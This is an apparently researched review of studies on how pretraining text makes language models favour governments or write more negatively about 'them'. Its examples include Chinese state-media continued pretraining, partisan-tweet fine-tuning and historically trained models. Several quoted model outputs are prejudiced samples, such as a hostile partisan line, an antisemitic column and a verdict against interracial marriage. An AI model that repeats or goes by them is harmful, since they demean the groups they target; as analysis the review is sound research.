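Study 3 is the most important of the six because it is the only one in which the researchers changed what a model read. They started with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese and probably almost no state-coordinated media. They then continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

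- scripted news
- other news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, without documents that resembled state-coordinated media

The researchers then instruction-tuned every version on the same 6,706 examples, most of them in English. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 that had only been instruction-tuned. If the added text made no difference, each version's answers should be judged more favourable about half the time.

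After 6,400 training examples, the version trained on scripted news won almost 80% of the comparisons. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the training used at most about 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable, but by less.

The win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, not how much more favourable it is. The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", give an idea of how large the change was after 64,000 examples.

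| Added text | Answer, in short |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Other state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country |

All versions had the same post-training, so the differences between them must come from the added text. This is causal evidence that next-token training on a government's news can make a model more favourable to that government, even when no developer rewards such answers.

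The design also helps test the main rival explanation, that text in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to state control. Chinese writers may be patriotic, for example, or less inclined to criticise their own country in public. The result for general web text suggests this explanation is partly right, since the model became more favourable to China even though the researchers had removed everything that resembled state-coordinated media. But scripted news had a larger effect, so the language can't be the whole explanation.

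The effect of state control itself is harder to isolate. The scripted news was largely about public affairs, while the web text covered many subjects, so part of the gap between them may come from the difference in subject. The other newspaper articles are closer in subject to the scripted news, but they also come from a controlled press. The experiment has no version trained on Chinese-language political news from an independent press. Web text written under censorship also reflects state influence, so the gap would understate the effect of state control.

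### How far the experiment applies to real models

Llama 2 13B was small and already old when the paper appeared. Waight and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which is also small. To save computing power, they also trained only a limited set of added parameters and left the original weights unchanged.

A more serious problem is that the researchers added text to a finished model instead of changing its original corpus. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the state news came after everything else in pretraining. One of the journal's reviewers objected that a real corpus mixes government text with neutral and even opposing text, while the added training used almost nothing but propaganda. The researchers replied that state text makes up a large share of what CulturaX contains on leaders and institutions,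 and that instruction tuning came after the news. This only partly answers the objection, because the state's share was about a quarter even on the most affected subject, whereas in the experiment it was all of the added text.

The instruction tuning is a weak point. When the researchers translated the same examples into Chinese, the effect of the state news became smaller. Part of the original result may therefore have survived because the later training was in English and did little to change the model's behaviour in Chinese. Commercial assistants get far more post-training than 6,706 examples, in many languages. Waight and colleagues present the study as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but the 80% isn't an estimate for any commercial model.

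### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If state text has the same effect on commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, because they draw more on Chinese training text when answering in Chinese. In Study 4, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants who read Chinese then compared each pair of answers. Both answers were presented in the same language, using translation, so the assistants couldn't tell which was originally in Chinese. They picked the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

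With a language model as judge, the figures for China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Correcting the judge's ratings with a sample of human ratings changed these figures little. The same lean appeared in Study 5, which used questions from real users, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

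These assistants had been through full commercial post-training, which evidently didn't remove the difference. But the two studies can't show where the difference came from. The result for other countries rules out the explanation that answers in Chinese are more positive about everything, but not patriotism, which would also produce a lean specific to China. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. State media that defends friendly governments would explain this better than national pride would. Even so, people who read such media may come to agree with it and write the same things themselves, which would make it difficult to separate state text from public opinion.

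Study 6 is a better test of whether patriotism explains the results. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, such as Sweden, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. Models favoured the home country more where the press was less free. According to Waight and colleagues' project website, in the countries with the freest press there was little difference between the home language and English, and sometimes a slight lean the other way. If the cause were simply that people everywhere write more kindly about their own country, models should favour the home country even where the press is free.

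The pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and for most models with Spanish or Chinese in place of English. It is still a correlation across 37 countries, with only six each in the groups with the least and the most press freedom. Countries with a controlled press also differ in many other ways, including how much independent text exists in their language. Part of the pattern may come from free presses criticising their own governments rather than from controlled presses praising theirs.

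Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and that each result could have a more benign explanation. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative. Their case that an influence exists is convincing, mainly because study 3 supplies a cause and study 6 makes plain patriotism a less likely explanation. The size of the influence in a commercial model remains unknown.

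### Favour toward a government and hostility toward its opponents

All of these results concern favour toward a government, which neither implies hostility toward its opponents nor follows from it. A model could call China a democracy and still describe Uyghurs with sympathy, or it could be harsh about both the party and its critics. Of the four levels, study 3 shows at most association, and that association favours the government.

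The paper, its supplement and its project website report no results on ethnic minorities, religious groups or dissidents. The questions cover topics such as whether a leader was a dictator, whether a country's courts are trustworthy and whether its elections are fair. The project's page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes the questions in study 3 as about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. No study gave a model a task to do on behalf of a group, so the studies provide no evidence of worse treatment either.

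Real users ask about the government's critics. One user in the ChatGPT collection accuses "public intellectuals" of misleading people under the guise of criticising the government, and asks whether too many such intellectuals would do harm. Study 5 excluded such questions unless they mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Study 6 comes closest to testing how models treat domestic opponents. For most countries it asked about two leaders from the government and two from the opposition, but it reports the results for all leaders together. The judge also had to say which answer was more favourable to the country, and it isn't clear how an attack on an opposition politician should count. The link with press freedom was much weaker for leaders than for countries and institutions. The researchers attribute this to the reluctance of models, especially Claude, to judge political figures. Another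 possibility is that a controlled press praises the government's leaders and attacks their opponents, in which case combining the results would hide both effects. Separate results for government and opposition leaders could settle this for many countries. They couldn't for Vietnam or Turkmenistan, two of the six countries with the least press freedom, because GPT-4o, which drew up the lists of leaders, named none from the opposition.

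The available results on foreign rivals show little sign of hostility. In study 3, training on Chinese news had much less effect on answers about other countries, including the United States and Britain, than on answers about China. In study 4, commercial models' answers about those two countries were not clearly harsher in Chinese, and GPT-4o's answers about the United States were somewhat more favourable in Chinese. Study 6 also included questions about the United States in all 37 languages. Answers in the languages of countries with a controlled press weren't generally less favourable to the United States, though they were somewhat more favourable to China.

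In one comparison, however, DeepSeek-R1's answers were less favourable than GPT-4o's to the United States, Britain and Germany. The two models come from different companies and had different post-training, so the gap can't be traced to state media. It could also arise because GPT-4o's answers are too favourable to Western countries.

The studies don't rule out that state media can teach hostility, because they mostly asked about the subjects it praises. If a government's news regularly condemns a group, a model should learn the condemnation in the same way as it learns the praise. A fairly easy direct test would be to ask the versions of Llama from study 3 about Uyghurs, Tibetans and Falun Gong, then give them CrowdStrike's coding tasks. If the version trained on scripted news did worse work for those groups than the version trained on web text, that would be evidence that pretraining text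 can lead to worse treatment, which the DeepSeek case doesn't provide. Tests of how Chinese models complete sentences about "them" measure hostility more directly, but they don't isolate the effect of state media.

### What censorship removes

A government can also shape a corpus by deleting text. Waight and colleagues pair censorship, which removes criticism, with coordination, which floods the data with the state's version. Study 3 tests only coordination. Ahmed and Knockel (2024) studied how online censorship affects language models, and Waight and colleagues cite them among the evidence that models answer the same questions differently in different languages.

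Censoring favourable documents about a group could make a model more hostile toward it than publishing new hostile ones would. Suppose a country's internet has 100 documents about a banned movement, of which 50 are hostile and 50 are favourable. If the government publishes 45 more hostile documents, the hostile share rises from 50% to 95 out of 145, or 66%. If it instead deletes 45 of the favourable ones and publishes nothing, the share rises to 50 out of 55, or 91%. A model trained on the remaining text would then predict hostility toward the movement about nine times in ten.

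A search like study 1 can't detect this, because it can only match text that exists. Comparing answers in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, with answers in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong might reveal it, because the language is largely the same but the censorship differs. The comparison would probably understate the effect, though, because training on scripted news in simplified characters carried over strongly to questions in traditional ones in study 3.

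Deleting text about a group doesn't always make a model more hostile to it. If censors remove nearly everything about the group, including attacks on it, the model has little Chinese text to learn from and may rely on text in other languages. It could then describe a movement such as Falun Gong more sympathetically than Chinese state media would.

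## Hostility toward "them" in models before and after instruction tuning

The state media studies mostly measured favour toward a government. Hu and colleagues looked for hostility more directly, in what models write about "them". They started from an old finding in social psychology that people favour their own group and distrust others, even when the groups differ only in something trivial, such as which painter they prefer. Outgroup hostility in a model is the equivalent tendency to describe "them" more negatively than "us".

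The 2023 preprint covers 56 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and the first Gemma, so its results describe older models. Each model completed the openings "We are" and "They are" until it had produced 1,000 usable sentences for each. A second model then classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

### What the odds ratio measures

The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. The smallest GPT-2 wrote 275 negative sentences out of 1,000 about "them" and 139 out of 1,000 about "us", which gives

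odds ratio = (275 / 725) / (139 / 861) ≈ 0.379 / 0.161 ≈ 2.35

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A ratio of 2.35 means the odds of a negative sentence were 135% higher for "they", although the number of negative sentences was only about twice as high (275 versus 139). The published figure for this model is 2.34 because the regression also adjusts for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

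Across all 56 models in the preprint, the odds of a sentence being negative were 115% higher for "they" sentences than for "we" sentences, an odds ratio of 2.15. About 22% of the "they" sentences were negative, compared with about 12% of the "we" sentences. The pool includes 43 base models and 13 instruction-tuned models that could still complete a bare sentence. The raw counts give a ratio of about 2.2 for the base models and about 1.8 for the instruction-tuned ones. Gates Cambridge's *Are AI models as divided as we are?*, a news item on the later journal version, covers more than 70 models and puts the increase for base models at about 70%.

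A model can have a high ratio without writing a lot of hostile text. LLaMA-13B had one of the highest ratios, at 7.9, but only 141 of its 1,000 "they" sentences were negative, about half as many as GPT-2 wrote. Its ratio was high because it wrote just 20 negative sentences about "us". The models with the largest share of negative sentences about "them", up to 38%, were from Meta's older OPT family, and most of their ratios were near 2.

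### Comparison with human text

Hu and colleagues collected sentences with the same two openings from four pretraining corpora and scored them the same way. The odds of a negative sentence were 69% higher when it opened with "they", so the slant was already in the training text. The slant in 42 of the 56 models was statistically indistinguishable from this human average.

Overall, the models are still more hostile toward "them" than human text is, and the gap also appears when models are compared with the corpus they were trained on. The Pile, a large public corpus, had a ratio of 1.43, while the eight Pythia models trained on it had ratios between 1.79 and 2.85. A model that predicts its corpus perfectly should match it, so these models seem to mildly exaggerate the hostility in their training text. However, the difference may come from the test. The human sentences mostly come from the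 middle of documents, where earlier sentences have established who "they" are, while the models' sentences had no earlier context. The models' text was also generated with a setting that drops the least likely words, which can make common patterns more common.

### Changing what the model reads

Hu and colleagues took 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families and trained them further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The training was ordinary next-token prediction, without ratings or example answers, so it counts as continued pretraining. Before this training, the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher for "they" than for "we", and afterwards they were 550% higher. The odds of a negative sentence roughly doubled for "we" and rose about sevenfold for "they". For example, the GPT-2 version trained on Republican tweets produced the sentence "They are the evil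 Democrats who have failed America."

Hu and colleagues then varied the training tweets by removing half or all of the positive sentences with a word like "we", the negative sentences with a word like "they", or both. Including the full set, this made seven versions of the training data, and they trained a fresh copy of the smallest GPT-2 on each.

| Sentences removed | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
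| None | Both biases rise sharply |
| Half of either kind | Slightly lower than with all the tweets |
| All of one kind | Lower again |
| All of both kinds | Back to GPT-2's original level or below it |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between corpora and models. Models trained on different corpora usually also differ in size, developer and other ways, any of which could explain why one is more hostile. Here the starting model and training procedure were the same, and hostility fell as more of the suspected cause was removed. The filter and the final test also classified sentiment with different methods, so the drop isn't just an artifact of using the same classifier for both.

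Having less text to train on cannot explain why GPT-2's preference for "us" fell almost to nothing, well below its original level, when both kinds of sentence were removed. A model that trains less changes less, so less training could only leave GPT-2 closer to where it began. The content of the remaining tweets must have caused the drop. However, none of the seven versions removed a random selection of sentences of the same size, which would have tested the effect of less text directly.

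The model's odds of writing a negative "they" sentence fell only slightly, less than in proportion to the number removed from its data. If a model copied its data exactly, removing half of these sentences would halve the odds. The drop may have been small partly because the filter searched for pronouns, so it left in hostile tweets that named the other party instead. A developer who removed only the most recognisable form of hostility from a corpus might have the same problem.

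Fine-tuning on tweets also differs from pretraining in ways that probably enlarge the effect. As with the scripted news in the state media experiment, the tweets came last and weren't mixed with other text. In political tweets, "they" very often means the other side. A model trained on a mixed corpus could learn to use a hostile tone only in text that looks like a partisan tweet. After training on tweets alone, it is likely to continue any bare "They are" as if it began a partisan tweet. Hu and colleagues chose this method because training models from scratch was too expensive. Their results show that next-token training can teach a model to produce hostile text, the second of the four levels, but the 550% figure isn't an estimate for any model trained on an ordinary corpus.

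### What instruction tuning changes

Most chat models can't be tested with a bare prompt. Given only "They are", GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the tuned models a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". Of 28 tuned models, only two versions of Dolly 2.0 still showed outgroup hostility by the study's strict threshold. The odds ratio for outgroup hostility was 1.00 for GPT-4 and slightly below 1 for the three Llama 2 chat models.

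The prompt changed along with the model, so this comparison alone can't show that instruction tuning removed the hostility. Gemma-7B was tested in enough ways to separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Odds ratio for outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, base | Bare opening | 8.42 |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | Bare opening | 8.66 |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | Request with context | 1.27 |

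Tuning made no difference on the same prompt. The hostility disappeared only when the prompt was a request, the format in which people normally use such a model. So the tuned model probably still had the association from pretraining but didn't express it when answering as an assistant. This result comes from only one model, and Dolly 2.0 at 12 billion parameters behaved differently, with a ratio of about 1.9 on both prompts.

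A fairer comparison keeps the prompt fixed and pairs base models with tuned models of the same size from three families. In these pairs, instruction tuning lowered the odds ratio for outgroup hostility by about a quarter, far less than the drop to 1 that the headline comparison suggests. It did not change ingroup solidarity (the tendency to write more positively about "us").

The bias also persisted in actual use. In a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the odds that a sentence by ChatGPT was negative were 40% higher when it began with "They are" than when it began with "We are". In conversations with 25 other models, the odds were 78% higher. The gap was larger in the users' own sentences, at 120% and 208% respectively. Some of the models' negative sentences must have been answers to requests for a villain's speech or an angry letter, so the models didn't produce all of this hostile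 text without being asked.

### The same test in Chinese

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, ran a similar test on five base and five instruction-tuned Chinese models and collected 297,600 responses. Written Chinese has two words for "they" when it refers to people, both pronounced *tāmen*. One is the default for men, mixed groups and groups of unknown gender, and the other is only for women.

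The base models leaned more toward hostility to "them" than toward warmth about "us". Nearly all of the ten models had odds ratios above 1 on both measures, but many of the ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2, especially among the tuned models. A ratio of 1.2 is a small difference. If 20% of the sentences about "us" were negative, 23% of those about "them" would be. Each sentence's sentiment label came from a vote among three automatic classifiers, and the labels matched human judgment for 83.5% of a sample of 200 sentences.

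Liu and colleagues also scored the sentences for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences about "them" scored higher in nearly all the models, typically by 0.01 to 0.04. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxicity tended to remain. Several models, mainly base models, produced more toxic sentences with the word for a group of women than with the default word. In tuned models, the odds of a negative sentence were about the same for the two words.

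The comparison of base and tuned models has the same weakness as the English comparison, because Liu and colleagues added a context sentence to help tuned models that refused to complete a bare opening. The filter for short or repetitive sentences also discarded most of the output of one tuned model, Qwen3-8B, including 85% of its "we" sentences, so its results are less reliable than the rest.

For named groups, Liu and colleagues used 240 descriptions in openings such as "As Koreans, we are" and "As Koreans, they are". They report results by category for the base version of Qwen3-8B. The odds ratios typically exceeded 1.4 for gender, race and nationality, but were near or below 1 for ethnicity, a category that includes Tibetans and Han Chinese. These ratios compare "we" with "they" for the same group, not one group with another, so a low ratio doesn't rule out hostility toward Tibetans.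 A model that wrote hostile sentences about Tibetans equally often after both pronouns would have a ratio of 1.

Liu and colleagues suggest that uneven safety training may explain the differences between categories. But a base model hasn't been through post-training, so its pretraining text, or a developer's filtering of that text, seems a more likely cause.

### Who "they" are

The word "they" often doesn't refer to a group of people. In the English study, the sentence "They are in the business of collecting a fee for doing research for you" is about a company. In other sentences, "they" could refer to shoes or side effects. The Chinese study avoids confusing people with things, because Chinese has a third written form of "they" that is used for things.

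Web pages that begin a sentence with "We are" are often selling something, so part of the warmth toward "us" may be advertising. For example, one GPT-2 sentence describes "us" as talented young people on their way up, as a company's home page might. If advertising makes "we" sentences unusually positive, "they" sentences will look hostile by comparison. To check whether subject matter explained the gap, Hu and colleagues sorted the sentences into 60 topics and adjusted for topic. Outgroup hostility remained in 37 of 51 models, so topic explains only part of the gap. They also prompted GPT-2 with "As women, they are" and similar openings for several other groups, and got results like those for the pronoun alone.

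Negative sentiment is not the same as hostility. The classifier labeled a polite apology from a business that couldn't change its terms as negative. In the Chinese study, a base model wrote, "They are often labeled as 'bad women.'" This sentence reports a prejudice and could come from an article against it. The English models' sentences about "them" were also more often positive (32%) than negative (22%), which would be unlikely if the models were generally hostile to outsiders. Most of these models are better described as less warm about "them" than about "us", except for those trained on partisan tweets.

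### Newer models

*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) later repeated parts of the comparison and found the gap in five newer model families, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1 and Grok-3.0. The size of the gap varied with the persona in the prompt. All of these models had been through post-training, so the gap can't be traced to one stage of training.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, covers four base models, the newest of which is Llama-3 8B. The researchers generated 30-token continuations of 75 matched pairs of prompts and scored the words for happiness. In all four models, text about "us" scored higher than text about "them", though both were positive on average. The study's scores for the single next word were instead slightly higher for "they" in every model. So the slant seems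 to develop over a phrase, and a check of next-word probabilities could miss it.

They also looked for the connections in each model that most affected the scores for "we" and for "they". The two sets overlapped by 76% in the small GPT-2 but by only 33% in Llama-3 8B. If favour toward "us" and hostility toward "them" are partly separate in larger models, training could reduce one and leave the other, as instruction tuning did in the paired English models. Cutting these connections isn't a practical remedy because it also damaged the models' general language ability.

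### From sentences to treatment

None of these tests lets a model help or harm the people it describes. Some newer experiments come closer by letting models divide rewards. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) sorted eight copies of a model into two arbitrarily named groups and had them divide points among their peers. When an agent could split ten points between a member of each group without giving up any of its own, the label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism. The experiment covered 15 OpenAI models.

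This looks like worse treatment, the third level, but much of it came from the design. The choice required no sacrifice and gave the agents only a group label to go on, which encourages favouritism. When the agents saw a history in which their own group shared equally, the favouritism fell to about zero in all 15 models. When an outsider had been generous and a member of their own group stingy, 11 of the models favoured the outsider. The groups were also invented, so no training text could have taught hostility to either one. At most, the models learned a general rule about groups from human writing, and because all of them were finished assistants, post-training could have contributed.

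Some assistants refuse some of these tasks. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B refused 14% when the prompt didn't name the experiment and 24% when it did. Its remaining answers showed modest favouritism when the experiment was named. Leaving out refusals could therefore distort the result in either direction.

Judgments about named groups provide a better comparison between base and tuned models. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave people and 11 models the same short descriptions of invented applicants, employees and neighbours. In one task, they took the role of a landlord and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property. People rated trans women 0.21 points below men. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated trans women 0.18 points below men, and the instruction-tuned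 version rated them 0.05 points above men.

That base model therefore showed slightly worse treatment in a hypothetical decision before any post-training. The pattern was not general, since the Mistral base model favoured trans women by 0.17 points and Llama's smaller base model showed no difference. Base models also often failed to give a usable rating, so their results are based on fewer answers.

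Instruction tuning didn't always make models less biased. Weeber and colleagues also used a test that asks questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two people did something wrong, and scores how far the incorrect answers follow stereotypes. They write that base models were more biased, but their figures show this only for the two pairs of Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B, tuning cut the score from 12.0 to 4.3. For Mistral it rose from 2.2 to 11.9, and for the larger Llama it stayed at 6.1. A base model may score low only because it guesses at random, which favours neither side.

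Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" lead tuned models to give the socially desirable answer they learned in post-training. If so, tests that name a group will underestimate prejudice that appears when a prompt only implies the group, for example through the way a person speaks.

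## Models trained only on historical text

The models discussed so far learned mainly from the modern web, and many had also been post-trained. A few researchers have instead trained models from scratch on text from before a cutoff date, such as 1918. These models can't have learned hostility from internet forums, and their base versions had no safety training that could have added or hidden it. If such a base model disparages a group when the prompt doesn't mention one, it almost certainly learned to do so from the historical text.

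Training a model only on historical text resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher vary the suspected cause. The experiments with Chinese state news and partisan tweets trained an existing model on additional text, whereas a historical model learns only from old text. Modern base models also write more negatively about "them" than about "us". But Levine, Duvenaud and Radford point out in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that these models are all closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models generated.

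Researchers can use a model trained only on old text to show that pretraining is enough to produce hostility, but without a proper control they can't tell which documents were responsible. The control would be a second model whose corpus differs only in the hostile text. Researchers have tried this kind of manipulation with stories about misbehaving AI.

### The models

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports the only measured rate of unprompted prejudice in one of these models. Szymon Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, collected 294,369 Polish documents, mostly newspaper and magazine issues, and trained three small models on them for about $104.

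The English-language models are larger. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens, 97.7% of them from books in Harvard's library. TimeCapsule, the subject of Grigorian and Yaghoobian's *TIMECAPSULE* (2026), was trained mainly on British publications. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, explains the aims of Ranke-4B, a family of models from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne.

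| Model | Period of the text | Parameters | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1800–1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | None |
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | None |
| Ranke-4B | Up to cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | Fine-tuning on text from before the cutoff |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | None for the base version; answers built from pre-1913 text for the others |
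| Talkie | Up to the end of 1930 | 13 billion | None for the base version; old reference books, then feedback from Claude, for the chat version |

The tuned versions don't isolate the effect of pretraining, and some were also exposed to modern influence. Levine and colleagues first tuned Talkie on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, and later trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that AI feedback made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in TypewriterLM's tuning examples to words from a pre-1913 source passage plus some function words. But Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a modern model helped choose which examples to keep.

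### Text from after the cutoff

Library catalogues often give the wrong date, so later text can end up in a historical corpus. Kocur searched the collection for later vocabulary and found 331 documents that mentioned Hitler, which would have weakened any claim about antisemitism learned from print before 1918. None remained after cleaning, and Kocur puts the known later text still in the corpus at between 0.04% and 0.38%. The largest model seems to know nothing about later events. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

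The English models are less strictly limited to text from their periods. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM answered a question about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a catalogue that dates a journal by the year it began. They warn that later social values may have leaked in too. Those would be harder to detect than facts, and they could make a model's output milder than the writing of its period.

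### What Wieszcz-XIX writes without being asked

Kocur gave the 349-million-parameter model the openings of documents that were outside the training set and named no group, then checked which groups appeared in what it wrote next. A word list flagged 320 of 2,577 continuations, or 12.42%, as referring to a national, ethnic or religious group (95% interval 11.1% to 13.7%). For the 107-million-parameter model, the share was 12.77%.

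These figures count mentions, so they would include a neutral news item about Hungarians. To measure prejudice, an annotator read 32 of the 320 flagged continuations in random order, with the charged words unmarked, and judged 3 of them prejudiced. The annotator followed a written criterion, which Kocur released with the data but didn't print in the paper.

Kocur says only that the 95% interval for this share spans "a factor of seven". Wilson's formula, a common choice for small counts, probably produced it. With p = 3/32, n = 32 and z = 1.96, it gives

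(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 3.2% to 24.2%

which is a factor of about 7.5. If the 32 are typical of the 320, about 30 of the 2,577 continuations were prejudiced, or 1.2%. The interval stretches from 0.4% to 3.0%, and any groups that the word list missed would raise the figure.

Judgments of what counts as prejudice also vary. When five modern language models applied the same criterion to 301 continuations flagged by an earlier version of the word list, the share they labeled prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. On the 27 continuations that the annotator had also read, the models' agreement with the annotator ranged from almost none to moderate (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.07 to 0.47). With only three prejudiced cases among the 27, these scores can't show which model was right.

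Even so, a few of the continuations were hostile, and the model had no post-training that could explain them. This is good evidence that pretraining alone can produce hostile text, though the rate was low. It is less clear whether the model was more hostile than its sources, because the paper gives no count of prejudiced passages in the original newspapers. Kocur did compare the model with its sources on a harmless feature, the choice between two Polish spellings. The newer spelling appeared 27% of the time in the model's text and 33% of the time in the original documents, a difference well within the margin of error. A model that reproduces spellings in proportion might well do the same with prejudice.

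### When the prompt names the group

Kocur also tried a prompt that almost invites hostility, a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", then a province of Austria-Hungary. The 107-million-parameter model continued with an antisemitic newspaper column that blamed the Jewish tavern-keeper, a stock figure of the time, for drunkenness and called him unfit for public office. The largest model's continuation was closer to a population report, with invented figures that contradicted each other.

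This is one sample from each model, so it can't establish a rate or show that the smaller model is more antisemitic. The phrase was also the standard name of a political debate. Continuing it with a hostile column shows that the model associates such a heading with that kind of article, more than that it tends to bring up Jews and attack them. The 1.2% estimate is better evidence of what the model does without encouragement, although it covers prejudice against every group and the paper doesn't report each group separately.

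### Talkie's answers to survey questions

Sources on the larger models offer more warnings than measurements. SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich*, a summary of the Ranke-4B project's documentation, says the models will reproduce the racism and misogyny in their training data and that only researchers will get access. Grigorian and Yaghoobian counted 4.99 male pronouns for every female one in TimeCapsule's corpus, and report that the model's internal representations of "progress" and "dominion" are close together. These results are at most associations, concerning who appears in the text and how it describes empire, and neither measures hostility to a particular group.

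In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral judgments from Talkie and GPT-5.5, mainly to see whether talking to Talkie would change how people today view the morals of the past. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences and had each model complete them with a judgment and a reason. Five of the questions were about interracial marriage, married women's paid work, women in high political office, same-sex relations and employing an openly homosexual teacher. The others covered subjects such as the death penalty and contraception.

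The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. Talkie, for example, said that interracial marriages were unsuccessful because racial differences prevented harmony. Participants who talked to it freely often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups differently.

The 10 out of 12 figure probably exaggerates how far the models differ overall. Yakura and colleagues looked for contested moral questions, and picked some of the candidates because public opinion on them had changed greatly. GPT-5.5 also took no side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so they allowed it only two verdicts.

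It is unclear whether Talkie's verdicts match the opinions of its time. Yakura and colleagues compared its usual verdict on the eight questions from Gallup, the polling company, with the oldest available poll, and the two agreed on five. Coin tosses would agree with the polls on at least five of the eight questions 36% of the time. The polls were also taken after Talkie's training text was written, so the mismatches could reflect a change in opinion.

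A larger problem for tracing the verdicts to pretraining is that the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the model. One appendix describes the version of Talkie that participants used as instruction-tuned, while another says the historical model has no instruction tuning. Only the base version would isolate the effect of pretraining. In the chat version, feedback from Claude would probably have made the model's views more modern, while a Victorian etiquette manual might have reinforced old ideas about married women.

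In either case, the experiment shows association rather than worse treatment. The prompt called for a judgment, so the model didn't produce one spontaneously. The sentence about a homosexual teacher comes closest to a decision about someone, but the experiment included no matching sentence about a heterosexual teacher for comparison.

### What survives in print

Old print is a poor sample of what people thought. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) notes that library collections hold what happened to survive and overrepresent Western material, and that a model may take a source literally without considering the author's position in society. According to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026), Polay, Farr and Jack argue in *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) that white, male, elite voices dominate Talkie's corpus, and that Talkie presents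 bigoted output as historical truth.

Talkie's answers are further evidence of whose writing it learned from. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian's account of testing the model, reports that 100 copies asked for the current year gave a median answer of about 1860. Nearly all of the 70 copies that described themselves did so as men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician or journalist. If hostility depends on the persona a model adopts, this default persona could make Talkie harsher about some groups than a model trained on a wider range of writers from the same years.

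In the Polish corpus, 78.6% of the text came from the Jagiellonian Digital Library, so the rate of prejudice partly reflects which newspapers one library collected and scanned. The scans are also poor. When Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand, 9 could not be fixed, often because the software had mixed up columns or neighbouring articles. A model trained on such pages could learn false connections between a group and an unrelated crime report, though nobody has checked whether this happened.

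These problems are serious for anyone studying what Poles thought in 1900. They matter less for whether a model can learn hostility from text, because it can also learn hostility from an unrepresentative newspaper. But they make it unsafe to apply the 1.2% figure to other corpora. The model is also tiny by current standards.

### From voicing prejudice to acting on it

A model that writes an antisemitic column has continued a newspaper in the style of its period, and it might still work as well for a Jewish client as for anyone else. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these models puts less effort into work for some groups than for others. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events, science questions, common sense and following instructions, and Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on language, numeracy, knowledge and programming, but neither team varied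 who the work was for.

CrowdStrike's coding tasks would be far too hard for these models. The only correct Python programs that Levine and colleagues' historical models wrote were single lines or small changes to examples in the prompt. If a model fails nearly every task for every client, the test can't show whether it does worse work for some clients than for others.

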